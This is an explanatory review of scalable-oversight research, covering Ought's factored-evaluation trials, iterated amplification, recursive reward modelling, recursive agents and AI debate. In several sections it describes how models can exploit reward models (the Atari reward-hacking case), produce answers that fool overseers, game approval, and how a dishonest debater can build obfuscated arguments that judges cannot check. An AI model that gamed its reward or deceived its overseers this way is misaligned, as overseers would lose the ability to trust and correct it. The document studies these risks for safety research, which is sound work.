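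Even these intervals are too favorable, because they are calculated as if Ought had fixed the settings in advance, when it chose them after seeing the data. Ought had set a threshold beforehand based on past work, but the new trial was too different for that threshold to be useful.

The depth-0 column gives some idea of how much a search like this can inflate a result. The judges had no evidence, yet the search still found a setting with perfect precision and 55% accuracy. Depth 2 did much better. If chance alone had decided which 11 claims passed, the probability that at least ten of them were true would have been less than 0.2%. That would be strong evidence if Ought had tested only one setting, but it picked this one from many because so few false claims got through, so the figure overstates the evidence. The judges' work probably carried some information about which claims were true,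 but measuring how much would require a new set of arguments judged with the same settings.

Ought also reported the depth-2 results under three other settings. The counts below follow from its figures for precision and recall.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 59% |
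| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 55% |

The last of these is barely better than always answering "false". All three use the same judgements, and none of the settings looks unreasonable. Few settings across the full range had both high accuracy and high precision, and Ought called the method's performance "brittle".

### Did the extra layer help?

The difference in accuracy between depths 1 and 2 is about two arguments in fifty. Ought said that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly, and called a closer comparison one of the most interesting pieces of follow-up work.

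Depth 2 also had a small unfair advantage. A judge who assessed the step from the subclaims to the root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, while a depth-1 judge could read 400 characters in total. Part of the extra text was template wording that contained no new information.

For factored evaluation, this non-result matters more than the 69%. At depth 1, people only judged a claim from a couple of quotations, which is easy to arrange. The argument for dividing the check is that more layers let limited judges handle larger questions. Ought hoped to show eventually that a depth-5 tree could settle more claims than a depth-2 tree, and that judges could evaluate claims about whole collections of books. The trial stopped at depth 2 and used reviews of about a page, so it barely tested whether more layers help with larger questions.

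*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) also reports a problem with depth, but in a different task, where language models look for limitations that a scientific paper doesn't admit to. One model makes a criticism and supports it with a quotation, another defends the paper, and the critic then has to revise or withdraw the criticism. A moderator may ask for a more specific criticism, but only one level below the original, because going deeper found few additional limitations and substantially reduced precision. The extra levels produce new criticisms, whereas in Ought's trees they supply evidence for an existing claim. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that deeper arguments would have helped in Ought's trial, but it isn't evidence that they would have failed.

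### Judges disagreed about the same step

Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors. Instead, it found that judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Judges gave higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones, but they tended to believe what they read. Their average judgements were mostly above 50%, even for claims the experts had written to be false. Some true claims convinced almost every judge, but no false claim was as widely recognised as false. The experts had read the review, so unsurprisingly they thought their false claims were easier to see through than the judges found them.

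Averaging more judgements wouldn't remove a tendency that the judges share. Taking a low percentile counteracts that tendency better because it gives more weight to the few judges who noticed something wrong. Ought would have accepted more false claims if it had used the mean.

The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of about 32 judgements per argument, so a single judgement well below 23% was enough to reject the claim. Under this rule, adding judges makes rejection more likely. If each judge has a 5% chance of badly misreading a sound step and giving it a very low probability, the step fails 19% of the time with four judges and 40% of the time with ten. Ought required at least four judges per step but didn't control how many more there were, so some steps faced a stricter test than others for reasons unrelated to the argument.

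A more moderate rule would have been to reject only the worst arguments, those in which at least one step had a 25th percentile below 25%. This would have rejected nine of the 25 arguments for false claims and only one of the 24 for true claims, but it would have let the other 16 false claims through. Although this cut-off comes from the same data as the others, the result fits the idea that limited judges can reject an answer more easily than they can vouch for one.

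### Context that doesn't fit into a quotation

Ought reviewed the wrong verdicts at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that had passed, one more than its reported precision implies. In eight of the nine cases, judges did not notice that some key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine arguments contained steps that were too complex, and seven had both problems.

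One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these quotations will probably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, as several details in the review suggest, such as one member of the group being a college graduate. The rebutter couldn't easily condense these details into a short quotation.

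Ought described the pattern with conditional probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the supporting quotation and *t* the text of the whole review. Then

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only the quotation thinks the claim is probably true, but a judge who also sees the review is nearly sure it is false. To move the first judge from 60% to 10%, the rebuttal has to change the odds from 3 to 2 in favour of the claim to 9 to 1 against it, so it must be 13.5 times as likely to appear in the review if the claim is false as if it is true. Three separate hints, each 2.4 times as likely if the claim is false, would together be enough, because 2.4<sup>3</sup> is about 13.8. But if the rebutter has room for only one, the judge will still think the claim about 38% likely. Ought found that 300 characters would sometimes have been enough where 200 were not.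 In other cases the relevant context was scattered over the whole review, which might be 5,000 characters long.

This kind of failure comes from the context limit, and more layers might reduce it. A rebutter could argue from each hint separately that the activists are adults, and another judge could then weigh the hints together.

### Evidence that was never there

Another false claim shows a problem that more space wouldn't have solved. It held that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. The expert offered four subclaims:

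- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four can be true while the root claim is false, because none of them shows that the political statement was what the reviewer was glad to see spread. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges who had just read about politics three times overlooked the gap.

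The rebutter couldn't point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation, and reviewers don't write sentences to deny claims later made about their reviews. An explanation in the rebutter's own words, such as "Nothing here says which aspect of the film the reviewer was glad about", would easily have fit into 200 characters.

A judge in the earlier game could have asked the experts what the reviewer was glad about. In the written format, the judge could not ask, and the argument's author chose which subclaims to include. An honest author would want a subclaim that connects the excitement to the politics, but an author making a false argument has a reason to leave it out.

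Ought proposed letting rebutters make their own claims, supported by quotations, which the other side could rebut in turn. That would have helped in this case, but it would also help malicious rebutters, who could explain away good evidence as well as point out bad evidence, and it would make the trees larger again. Ought also proposed training judges better and making the steps simpler, though simpler steps would also require larger trees. It hadn't tried any of these remedies and said it couldn't be confident that they would work.

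A single step in this example still required a lot of work, because the judges had to compare the exact wording of five statements and notice what was missing. Ought acknowledged that many steps required this kind of close reading, even though dividing the work was meant to make each part easy to check.

### True claims that failed

At the same setting, the rule rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the expert who wrote the argument contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. For instance, some experts chose vague root claims or made a subclaim more specific than it needed to be. Quality control could reduce such mistakes.

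Indirect evidence is a harder problem, and it contributed to six of the 12 rejections. One review described a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with other people's hostility until she snaps. A paragraph of the review describes how she deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. They might, but someone would still have to judge what the scenes together suggest about the film, and would need to see a good part of the paragraph to do so.

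Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may not have been the judges' fault, because the answer key was one expert's opinion of each claim. When Ought looked again, the truth of the claim was ambiguous in five of the 12 rejected cases, and three of the nine false claims that had passed weren't necessarily false. The answer key was therefore doubtful in eight of the 21 cases counted as wrong. The measured accuracy might have been higher with clearer claims.

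### Reasons for caution in the other direction

Other weaknesses may have made the method look better than it is. The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the trial, and Ought had told them to choose claims that a depth-2 argument would support well. The claims also stayed close to the text, so the results may not apply to questions that require longer chains of inference.

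Ought warned that untrained experts could be worse at supporting false claims than true ones, but didn't check whether they were. If so, judges might have rejected false claims because the arguments were clumsy, and would do worse against a more skilful liar.

The trial also had smaller problems. Ought changed the instructions to judges slightly while it was running. Because the pool of participants was limited, some people judged several steps of the same argument, which gave them context they weren't supposed to have. Ought scheduled the work to avoid this where it could, asked participants whether it had happened, and excluded the judgements of those who said yes. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of an argument.

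In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah wrote that he wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the low accuracy at depth 2. He thought it could well be specific to film reviews, and that the method might do better where answers are clearer. Ought also suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. The doubtful answer key and the trouble with irony support Shah's reading. But people want factored evaluation mainly for questions with indirect evidence and no clear answer, such as whether to have laser eye surgery. Success in arithmetic would show that the procedure can work, but not that it works for those questions.

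### Was this the last trial?

Owain Evans (2020) shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and presented them as evidence about whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. Around 2023, Wei Dai commented that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive". Dai asked whether this had been Ought's final update on the subject, what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about, and what this implied for factored cognition as an approach to alignment.

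It seems to have been the last such report, since Ought's *Updates* lists no later trial of factored evaluation with human judges. After the experiments ended, Ought (2020) built Elicit, which was a tool for judgmental forecasting before it became a research assistant. Judgmental forecasts are predictions that rest largely on human judgement because there is too little data for a statistical model. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still described factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches", and presented forecasting as a testing ground for delegating thinking to machines.

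Ought explained the change in a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. It wrote that choosing the right task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. It could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether they should have simplified the task further or the mechanism didn't work. The findings seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task and were unlikely to hold in real use. With a product, Ought could choose tasks based on what it planned to deploy. That reasoning supports ending trials like the one with film reviews, but it doesn't show whether better judges, clearer claims and deeper trees would have made factored evaluation work.

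## Amplification and reward modelling: from trees to training signals

Ought ran its trials with people in order to learn how to train models. When Stuhlmüller explained the switch to evaluation, he compared dividing a task to amplification with imitation as the distillation step, and dividing an evaluation to amplification with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In both cases, an overseer who can delegate to copies of the current model trains the next version.

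In its 2018 talk, Ought pointed out that automating 90% of the steps in a task isn't enough if the task takes exponentially many, because the remaining 10% is still exponentially large. A trained model has to replace whole branches of the tree. Suppose each worker asks two subquestions and the model learns to copy the results perfectly. After ten rounds of training, an overseer with two copies of the model can give the answer that a tree of 2,047 workers would have given.

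### Two ways to train on a tree

Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. The overseer could divide the question by asking which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each.

In the imitation loop, the overseer and copies of the model build an answer, and the model learns to reproduce it:

1. The overseer reads a question and writes subquestions.
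2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The overseer combines their replies into an answer.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give this answer when it sees only the original question.
5. The improved model becomes the helper in step 2, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the designs are a tram line and a network of express buses. The copies reply that the tram would carry more people, that it would cost twice as much, and that building it would close the main street for two years. The overseer decides that the extra capacity isn't worth the money and recommends the buses. The model then learns to recommend the buses for those reasons without asking any subquestions. It also has to learn the overseer's value judgement about how much capacity is worth, which was in none of the replies. In a later round, the copy that compares costs should give a better reply, because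 it will have learned from an overseer who split them into construction, maintenance and disruption.

In the reward loop, the model proposes an answer, and the overseer and copies of the model score it:

1. The model reads a question and proposes an answer.
2. The overseer writes subquestions about how good the answer is.
3. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
4. The overseer combines their replies into a score.
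5. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
6. The improved model proposes the next answers and helps to score them.

For the transport question, the model might recommend the buses in one attempt and, in another, recommend the tram without mentioning the closed street. The overseer asks the copies whether the cost figures fit comparable projects and whether the answer leaves out a serious risk. After reading the replies, the overseer gives the bus answer 0.8 and the tram answer 0.3. If the model gives the bus answer 20% of the time and the tram answer otherwise, its average score is 0.40. If it gave the bus answer 60% of the time, the average would be 0.60.

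A third attempt might propose starting with buses and keeping the tram's route free of new buildings. The overseer can give this a high score without having thought of it. In the imitation loop, the model would learn this answer only if the overseer or one of the copies had come up with it.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), a post by William Saunders, gives the reward update as

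score(*x*) × ∇ log *p*(*x*).

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives the answer *x*, and ∇ log *p*(*x*) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make *x* more likely. The model tries many answers, and for each one, training moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the answer's score. In the comments, Christiano added that the method needs a baseline, an estimate of the usual score. Subtracting the baseline makes answers that score below it less likely. He also said he usually named reinforcement learning as the intended distillation procedure.

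### The imitation loop in practice

In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested only the imitation loop. To reduce the overseer's work, they trained a second model to predict how the overseer splits a question and combines the replies. Four processes ran at once. The first recorded the overseer's decisions, and the second trained the predictor on these records. The third used the predictor and copies of the main model to answer many more questions, and the fourth trained the main model on those answers.

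In one of the five toy tasks, the model had to work out where an item ends up after dozens of identical shuffles. To find its position after 40 shuffles, the overseer asks for its position after 20, then asks where an item starting there will be after 20 more.

The models learned these tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed about twice as much computation per question, but only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program acted as the overseer, so the experiments give no evidence about whether people can divide real questions. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use a reward instead.

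They also argued that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their joint answer is still a better example than the model could have produced alone.

Recent work uses parts of this loop with a model in the overseer's place. In *D-CORE* (2026), a model splits a task that requires software tools into subtasks and reasons through each one. It then trains on the combined reasoning, so it learns to reproduce both the division and the result. Reinforcement learning follows. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the original idea of distillation. A separate model suggests subquestions that help the solver reach the right answer, and the solver then learns to produce the resulting solutions from the question alone. Its training problems come with known answers,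 which Christiano and colleagues wanted to do without.

### Why an imperfect copy needs a score

A model that copies the overseer exactly doesn't need a reward, because its answers already reflect whatever the overseer values and no exact copy is better than another. *Against mimicry* considers the objection that the person may be bad at the task, and suggests that the model could imitate a person who has help from another AI system, which is what the imitation loop does.

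If the copy is inexact, someone has to decide which errors matter, as with the block-stacking robot whose best imitation was to fail every time. Suppose the overseer's answer about transport is a twelve-page analysis that the model can't reproduce. One version of the model copies the first few pages word for word and then drifts into nonsense. Another explains in two rough paragraphs why the buses are better value. Counting matching words would give the first version the higher score. To score the second higher, someone or something has to judge how good each answer is, and that judgement is in effect a reward.

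The problem gets worse with more rounds, because the overseer's answers improve while the model that has to imitate them stays the same size. The overseer could simplify its answers until the model can follow them, but would then have to judge which simplifications preserve what matters. Even in the toy tasks, the trained model was always less accurate than the overseer and copies of the model it was imitating, and each extra level of division reduced accuracy slightly.

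Saunders thought that with unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both loops would lead to the same answers. In his version of imitation, the overseer scores each possible answer and keeps the best, and the model learns to give that answer. Dai and Shah objected that this isn't imitation in the usual sense. If an overseer considers only a few options because a wider search seems dangerous, a faithful imitator should do the same. Saunders replied that imitation doesn't in itself stop an overseer from searching through everything, and that it might be hard to limit the search without making the system less capable.

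Saunders expected a system with limited computation to learn faster by imitation when people's demonstrations are good, and faster by reward when the demonstrations are poor or hard to copy. A system could also mix the two. For example, it might learn to choose moves in a video game by reward, and learn to judge moves by imitating an overseer who asks subquestions about their consequences.

### Searching for whatever the check accepts

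A reward also favours answers that only look good, as Dai pointed out in a comment on Saunders's post. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 is a bad answer that fools the overseer and the copies into giving it top marks. A person who reads a hundred answers will probably never see one, but a model that makes a million attempts will produce about ten, and each time the training update will make that answer more likely.

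Saunders agreed, and thought his version of imitation had the same problem. He saw two possible but unproven remedies. The overseer could put more effort into each evaluation as the number of attempts grows, or could be strict enough to reject many good answers along with the bad ones. Ought's best rule for film reviews was strict in this way, rejecting more than half of the true claims. Dai suggested quantilization, choosing at random among the better answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

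Leike and colleagues describe an Atari example in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and used it to train a new agent. The reward assigned by the model kept rising, but the agent's actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend collecting feedback throughout training, so that people can correct the reward model when an agent finds a loophole. They still call this kind of exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

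### Imitative and approval-based amplification

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) treats the two loops as separate proposals, which he calls imitative amplification and approval-based amplification. He compares them by asking what each would produce if training were perfect and went on forever.

A model trained by imitation would give the answers of an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". People in the tree might do harm by accident or on purpose, but the tree contains only people, so its designers can choose them and tell them how to work.

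When models are trained on approval, the tree alternates between people and models. Each model is trained to give the answer that a person would most approve of, and that person has help from an older model trained the same way. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because any of the models might have learned to game the approval.

He also thinks a model trained on approval could be more useful than one that imitates people, if people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them. But the model could offer ideas that only sound good, and if their flaws take years to show, the method would seem to work better than it does.

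Hubinger mentions a compromise in which the person works out an answer before seeing the model's, then scores the model's answer by how close it is to their own. In the limit, this leads back to the tree of people. But the person has to produce an answer every time, which loses any advantage from checking being easier than answering.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more generally in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues, and explain why they think all six fail. Their defence is about imitating people, whereas amplification trains a model to imitate a person who relies on many AI helpers.

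### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, is a version of the reward loop in which the helpers are themselves trained to evaluate. A person first gives feedback on a simple task, such as summarising a plot. A reward model learns to predict this feedback, and its scores train a helper. The person and the helper then evaluate work on a harder task together, and their feedback trains a second agent, which can help evaluate the work of a third. The person still gives the verdict, however many helpers there are.

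Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Without help, a person would have to read a whole novel to give one score. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose.

These helpers each judge one aspect of the book, so the check avoids the problem of the 300 readers who see one page each. But some of them have to read the whole novel, and the person depends on their reports. If the plot summary omits the line that gives away the ending, the person's score won't account for that line.

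The proposal assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, but expect the assumption to hold for these too if the person asks for an explanation as well. The recursion also requires each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. If assessing a novel's prose took as much skill as writing one, training the helper would be as hard as training the agent that writes the novel.

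The person also has to divide the evaluation so that the parts cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether a transport plan works for wheelchair users, the agent may learn to sacrifice their access for a small improvement in something that affects the score. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of aspects to check and another could look for omissions.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether the helpers' mistakes accumulate. Suppose each generation of helpers adds 2 percentage points of wrong verdicts. If it also inherits all the earlier errors, 20% of verdicts are wrong after ten generations. If each generation instead corrects half of the errors it inherits, the error rate stays below 4%. They compare the hoped-for result to a proof by induction, in which each trustworthy generation helps to establish that the next is trustworthy.

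Hubinger classes the scheme as amplification with reward modelling as the distillation step. Approval-based amplification rewards each answer on its own, whereas a reward model can score a long series of actions, so an agent can learn strategies whose benefits come later. Hubinger warns that this might also lead models with different goals for the final result to compete for control of the tree.

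### Rewarding the workers in a generation tree

Stuhlmüller pairs generation with imitation and evaluation with reward as an analogy, but researchers can combine the parts differently. For example, they can train a model to imitate the verdicts of an evaluation tree, which produces a reward model that is quick to run. They can also use reward to train the workers in a generation tree.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single model to do the work at every point in a generation tree. Any copy can launch further copies to work on subtasks, up to a depth limit. The reward for each copy is

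its own success + λ × the average success of its direct helpers,

where λ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. If λ is 0.4 and a copy succeeds with two of its three helpers succeeding, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. Because the formula uses an average, a copy can't collect more simply by launching more helpers, although it could still raise the average by delegating trivial tasks.

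Each subtask needs its own measure of success. In a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, a program can check whether a helper made the right item. For questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, Gandhi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge the helpers. Their model learns to run a tree well and keeps using it after training, whereas distillation is meant to make the tree unnecessary.

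In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model do much of the judging as well. Before a copy of the model delegates a subtask, it writes a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria for success, and the model later scores the helper's work against it. If the criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the work scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on them, the reward is 0.65. A helper that doesn't complete the subtask gets zero.

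Lyu and colleagues used the same model to write the rubrics and do the work, but trained the two skills on separate rewards. With a shared reward, the two could adapt to each other, and scores could rise while the work stayed the same. To train rubric writing, they had several copies of the model attempt the same subtask and used a program or an outside model to determine which ones succeeded. A rubric gets a higher reward if it scores the successes above the failures by a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that gives a success 0.7 and a failure 0.6 falls 0.1 short and incurs a penalty of 0.1.

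Lyu and colleagues used a small model with 4 billion parameters to compare their method with that of Gandhi and colleagues. The crafting game is the one described above, and the coordination game requires agents to work together in a shared text world.

| Training method | Crafting tasks solved | Coordination tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward for each copy | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric scores, without training in rubric writing | 72.3% | 51.1% |
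| Rubric scores, with training in rubric writing | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for useful delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the training in rubric writing. That fits the results from the coordination game, where untrained rubrics didn't help and training added 9.2 points. But in the crafting game, switching to untrained rubrics added 3.3 points, while training added only 2.6. In the coordination game, the full method also needed fewer calls to the outside judge, about 36,000 compared with 148,000 for the pass-or-fail method.

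In both games, a program could check whether the copies had completed the overall task. Nobody has such a program for the transport question, so the experiments don't test whether a model's own rubrics would remain reliable there.

The table below compares these schemes with debate.

| Scheme | What it divides | Training signal | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Producing the answer | The overseer's answer, for the model to copy | The overseer can divide the question, and the model can copy the answer closely |
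| Approval-based amplification | Judging the answer | The overseer's score | The judgement withstands a model that searches for its mistakes |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judging the outcome, with trained helpers | Scores from a reward model that learns from the person's feedback | Judging is easier than producing, the helpers' tasks are simpler than the original, and together they cover everything that matters |
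| Debate | Judging the answer, along a path the debaters choose | The judge's choice of winner | Honest arguments beat dishonest ones |
| Recursive agents with pass-or-fail rewards | Producing the answer | Each copy's success, plus an optional bonus for its helpers' success | A program or judge can recognise success on each subtask |
| Recursive agents with their own rubrics | Producing the answer and judging the subtasks | Scores on criteria that the model writes | Outside checks keep high scores tied to real success |

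## Debate as evaluation along one branch

In debate, the two opposing models choose what to attack, and their choices decide which branch of the tree of subquestions the judge sees, so nobody works through the whole tree. Ought used the same idea in its Most Interesting Branch rule to make its trees smaller.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather in February, because neither debater expected those points to decide the matter. If Alice had then switched to Hawaii, she should have lost for giving up on showing that Alaska beats Bali. This one line of argument is evidence about the whole tree only if both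 debaters chose their best replies and it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat the second condition as something to test in each setting.

A debate judge, unlike Ought's film-review judges, usually reads the whole exchange and can therefore notice when two steps don't fit together, like the per-eye and per-patient risks in the laser surgery argument. But the exchange has to be short enough for one person to read, because debate doesn't divide the reading among several people. In theory, the judge may not need to read everything the debaters write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a measure of the least a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very little is enough even for complex problems.

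### What perfect debaters could establish

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,024. The right answer is 172, but Alice says 173. She also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds one round.

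Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only quick computations can decide any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. The same judge could decide only problems in P without debaters, and problems in NP with a single model supplying answers to check.

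The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and for large ranges even the fastest known method of counting primes takes impossibly long. The theorem also assumes a judge who follows a fixed procedure without mistakes, and it leaves open whether training would produce optimal debaters. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

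### Making debaters commit to a claim

At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried free-form debates between people on short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably tell who was right.

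The researchers therefore gave the debates a tree structure:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections to their own argument. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
4. When no contested objections are left, or the debaters reach a limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

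The judge may read earlier rounds for context but should rule only on the last one, so this format is closer to Ought's isolated steps than ordinary debate is.

Splitting up the argument made ambiguous wording more of a problem. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The dishonest debater can say that "between" includes 5 if the honest debater attacks the second count, and that it excludes 5 if the honest debater attacks the addition.

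Cross-examination is meant to stop this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, and the copy doesn't know which claim has since been attacked. If the copy says "between" includes 5, the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. If it says 5 is excluded, the only prime left is 7, so the second count is wrong. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues suggested questioning a teammate instead, one who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

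If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what a polynomial-time judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long certificates. Cross-examination also seemed to help in practice.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say where the error was. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem and described how to construct such arguments in formal logic.

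Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, *F*. The debater picks some statement *A* that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, then argues:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these steps is wrong. If *A* is true, the second step is wrong, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first step is wrong, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. The honest debater knows that there is a mistake but can't locate it without determining whether *A* is true.

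The dishonest debater can now defend each step in the same way, with a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 steps, and still only one is wrong. The most either debater can say about any step is that it has a 99.9% chance of being sound. If the honest debater picks one to attack, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, all of them will be sound about 90% of the time.

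A long, sound argument for a true claim can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. The dishonest debater insists that the sound argument contains a flaw but can't say where, and every step the judge checks is sound. If the argument has 1,024 steps and the judge initially thinks it equally likely to be sound or to have one flawed step, finding 100 sound steps lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 47%. For a 95% chance of finding the flaw if there is one, the judge would have to check 973 steps.

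Barnes and Christiano give a simpler case that uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no prime factors below some point and none above it. Anyone who could reliably tell which half of this claim is wrong could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why a factor is so hard to find.

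The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument about every physics question they had studied, and the judge couldn't tell it from an honest one. The honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims in each of two partly finished ones, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may still find the dishonest argument suspicious, but often because of experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check.

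When the debaters have limited computing power, the class of problems that debate can settle in theory shrinks from NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may use random numbers. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only two kinds of large argument, those short enough that random checks would find a flaw and those robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions weren't supported by either kind. The problem also affects amplification, because a tree may contain subquestions that the model can't answer, and the tree's output doesn't reveal this.

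### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by dropping the recursive splitting. In the basic version, the first debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The second debater points to a wrong step, and the judge checks it. The dishonest debater in the example above can no longer base a step on an unsettled *A*, because *A* would need a written justification too. An honest opponent can then find the false step by checking every step.

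"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both need only a feasible amount of computation. A dishonest debater gains nothing from having far more. The guarantee requires that there be a complete argument that people could check step by step and that is short enough for a debater to write out, and that the judge be right about the disputed step.

The length of the argument that the first debater must write out is a serious limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long for it to produce. For a large change to a program, the first debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, even though the opponent might only want to question one function.

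### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting the argument into claims but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim at issue.
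2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare what these imply about the original claim with the estimator's earlier probability. If the two disagree in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference.
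5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the estimator's last probability is scored against that judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one and so assign each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to choose a subclaim where the estimator is badly wrong, but will most likely choose a true one, where the estimator is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim the same way, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little, although the estimator never finds the flaw.

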